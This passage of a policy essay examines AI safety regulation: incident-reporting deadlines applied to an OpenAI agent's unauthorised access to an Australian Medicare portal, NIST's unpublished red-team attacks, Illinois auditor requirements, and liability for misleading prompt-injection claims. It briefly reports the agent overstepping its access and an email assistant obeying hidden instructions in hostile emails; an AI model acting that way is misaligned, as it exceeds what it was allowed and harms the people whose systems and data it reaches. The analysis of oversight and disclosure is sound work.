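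In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. It later apologised, admitting in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents.

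Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have applied to this breach, because it apparently killed or injured nobody and came nowhere near $1 billion in damage. If they had applied and OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's on 27 August, two weeks before the email. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because both periods start when the developer learns of an incident. A rule covering such a breach would need a much lower threshold, such as any unauthorised access to someone else's computer. Australia plans AI laws for 2027 that may include compulsory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

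### The 139 unpublished attacks

Public bodies also withhold results. NIST still hasn't published the 139 attacks that researchers found in its October 2024 exercise. The state laws wouldn't require it to, because they place duties on developers and state offices, and NIST is a federal agency. The companies whose systems were tested wouldn't have to publish the results either, unless the results belonged in a catastrophic-risk assessment.

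NIST has no product to sell, so it lacks the usual commercial reasons for secrecy, although the companies involved might have asked it to protect their own commercial interests. The reported reason was political pressure, and California would not let a developer redact a safety document for that reason. A short public version could have given the number of attacks of each type among the 139. It would have contained no working attacks, and companies could have used it to choose what to test, as they use Microsoft's taxonomy.

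### Auditors in Illinois

From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Audits elsewhere in the United States are mostly voluntary, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent requirement in California's or New York's law. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor the unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, but can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

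The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures and identify the information the auditor examined. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, so readers will at least know that someone outside the company has compared its public framework with its internal practice.

The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so a company could pass even if its email assistant obeys every hidden instruction it reads. For the catastrophic risks, the auditor should be able to check whether a published summary misrepresents the underlying results. The auditor's right to see "all materials reasonably necessary" should also help it look for abandoned tests.

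### Misleading statements

California, New York and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also prohibit large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. In California, only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

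These bans don't cover ordinary claims about prompt injection, but consumer-protection law can. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. A true claim can still be deceptive because of what it leaves out. If the email company advertised that its assistant had resisted the hostile email in all 50 retests, without mentioning that rewritten versions got through twice in 100 attempts, customers could reasonably conclude that the problem was solved.

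Securities law applies a similar principle to what companies tell investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud, but a half-truth can. Liability is stricter for a registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors who buy those shares can sue over a material error or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

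A cautious lawyer could conclude that a company publishing a failure rate should include enough detail to keep it from misleading anyone. The lawyer could also conclude that, if no law requires the rate, it's safer to publish nothing, or something too vague to be false. Courts often treat a boast such as "our most secure model yet" as sales talk that no sensible buyer would rely on. Liability for misleading statements therefore probably encourages vagueness about prompt injection at companies that would rather not publish. It should work better for catastrophic risks, because large developers have to publish something about them and can't avoid the risk of making a misleading statement by staying silent.

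Anthropic's registration statement is more encouraging. In the version it filed in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The wording is guarded, but readers can learn the basis for the conclusion, which they couldn't from the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's public August risk report. Liability to investors may have made Anthropic more precise, but METR criticised the August wording that same month, which could explain the change just as well.
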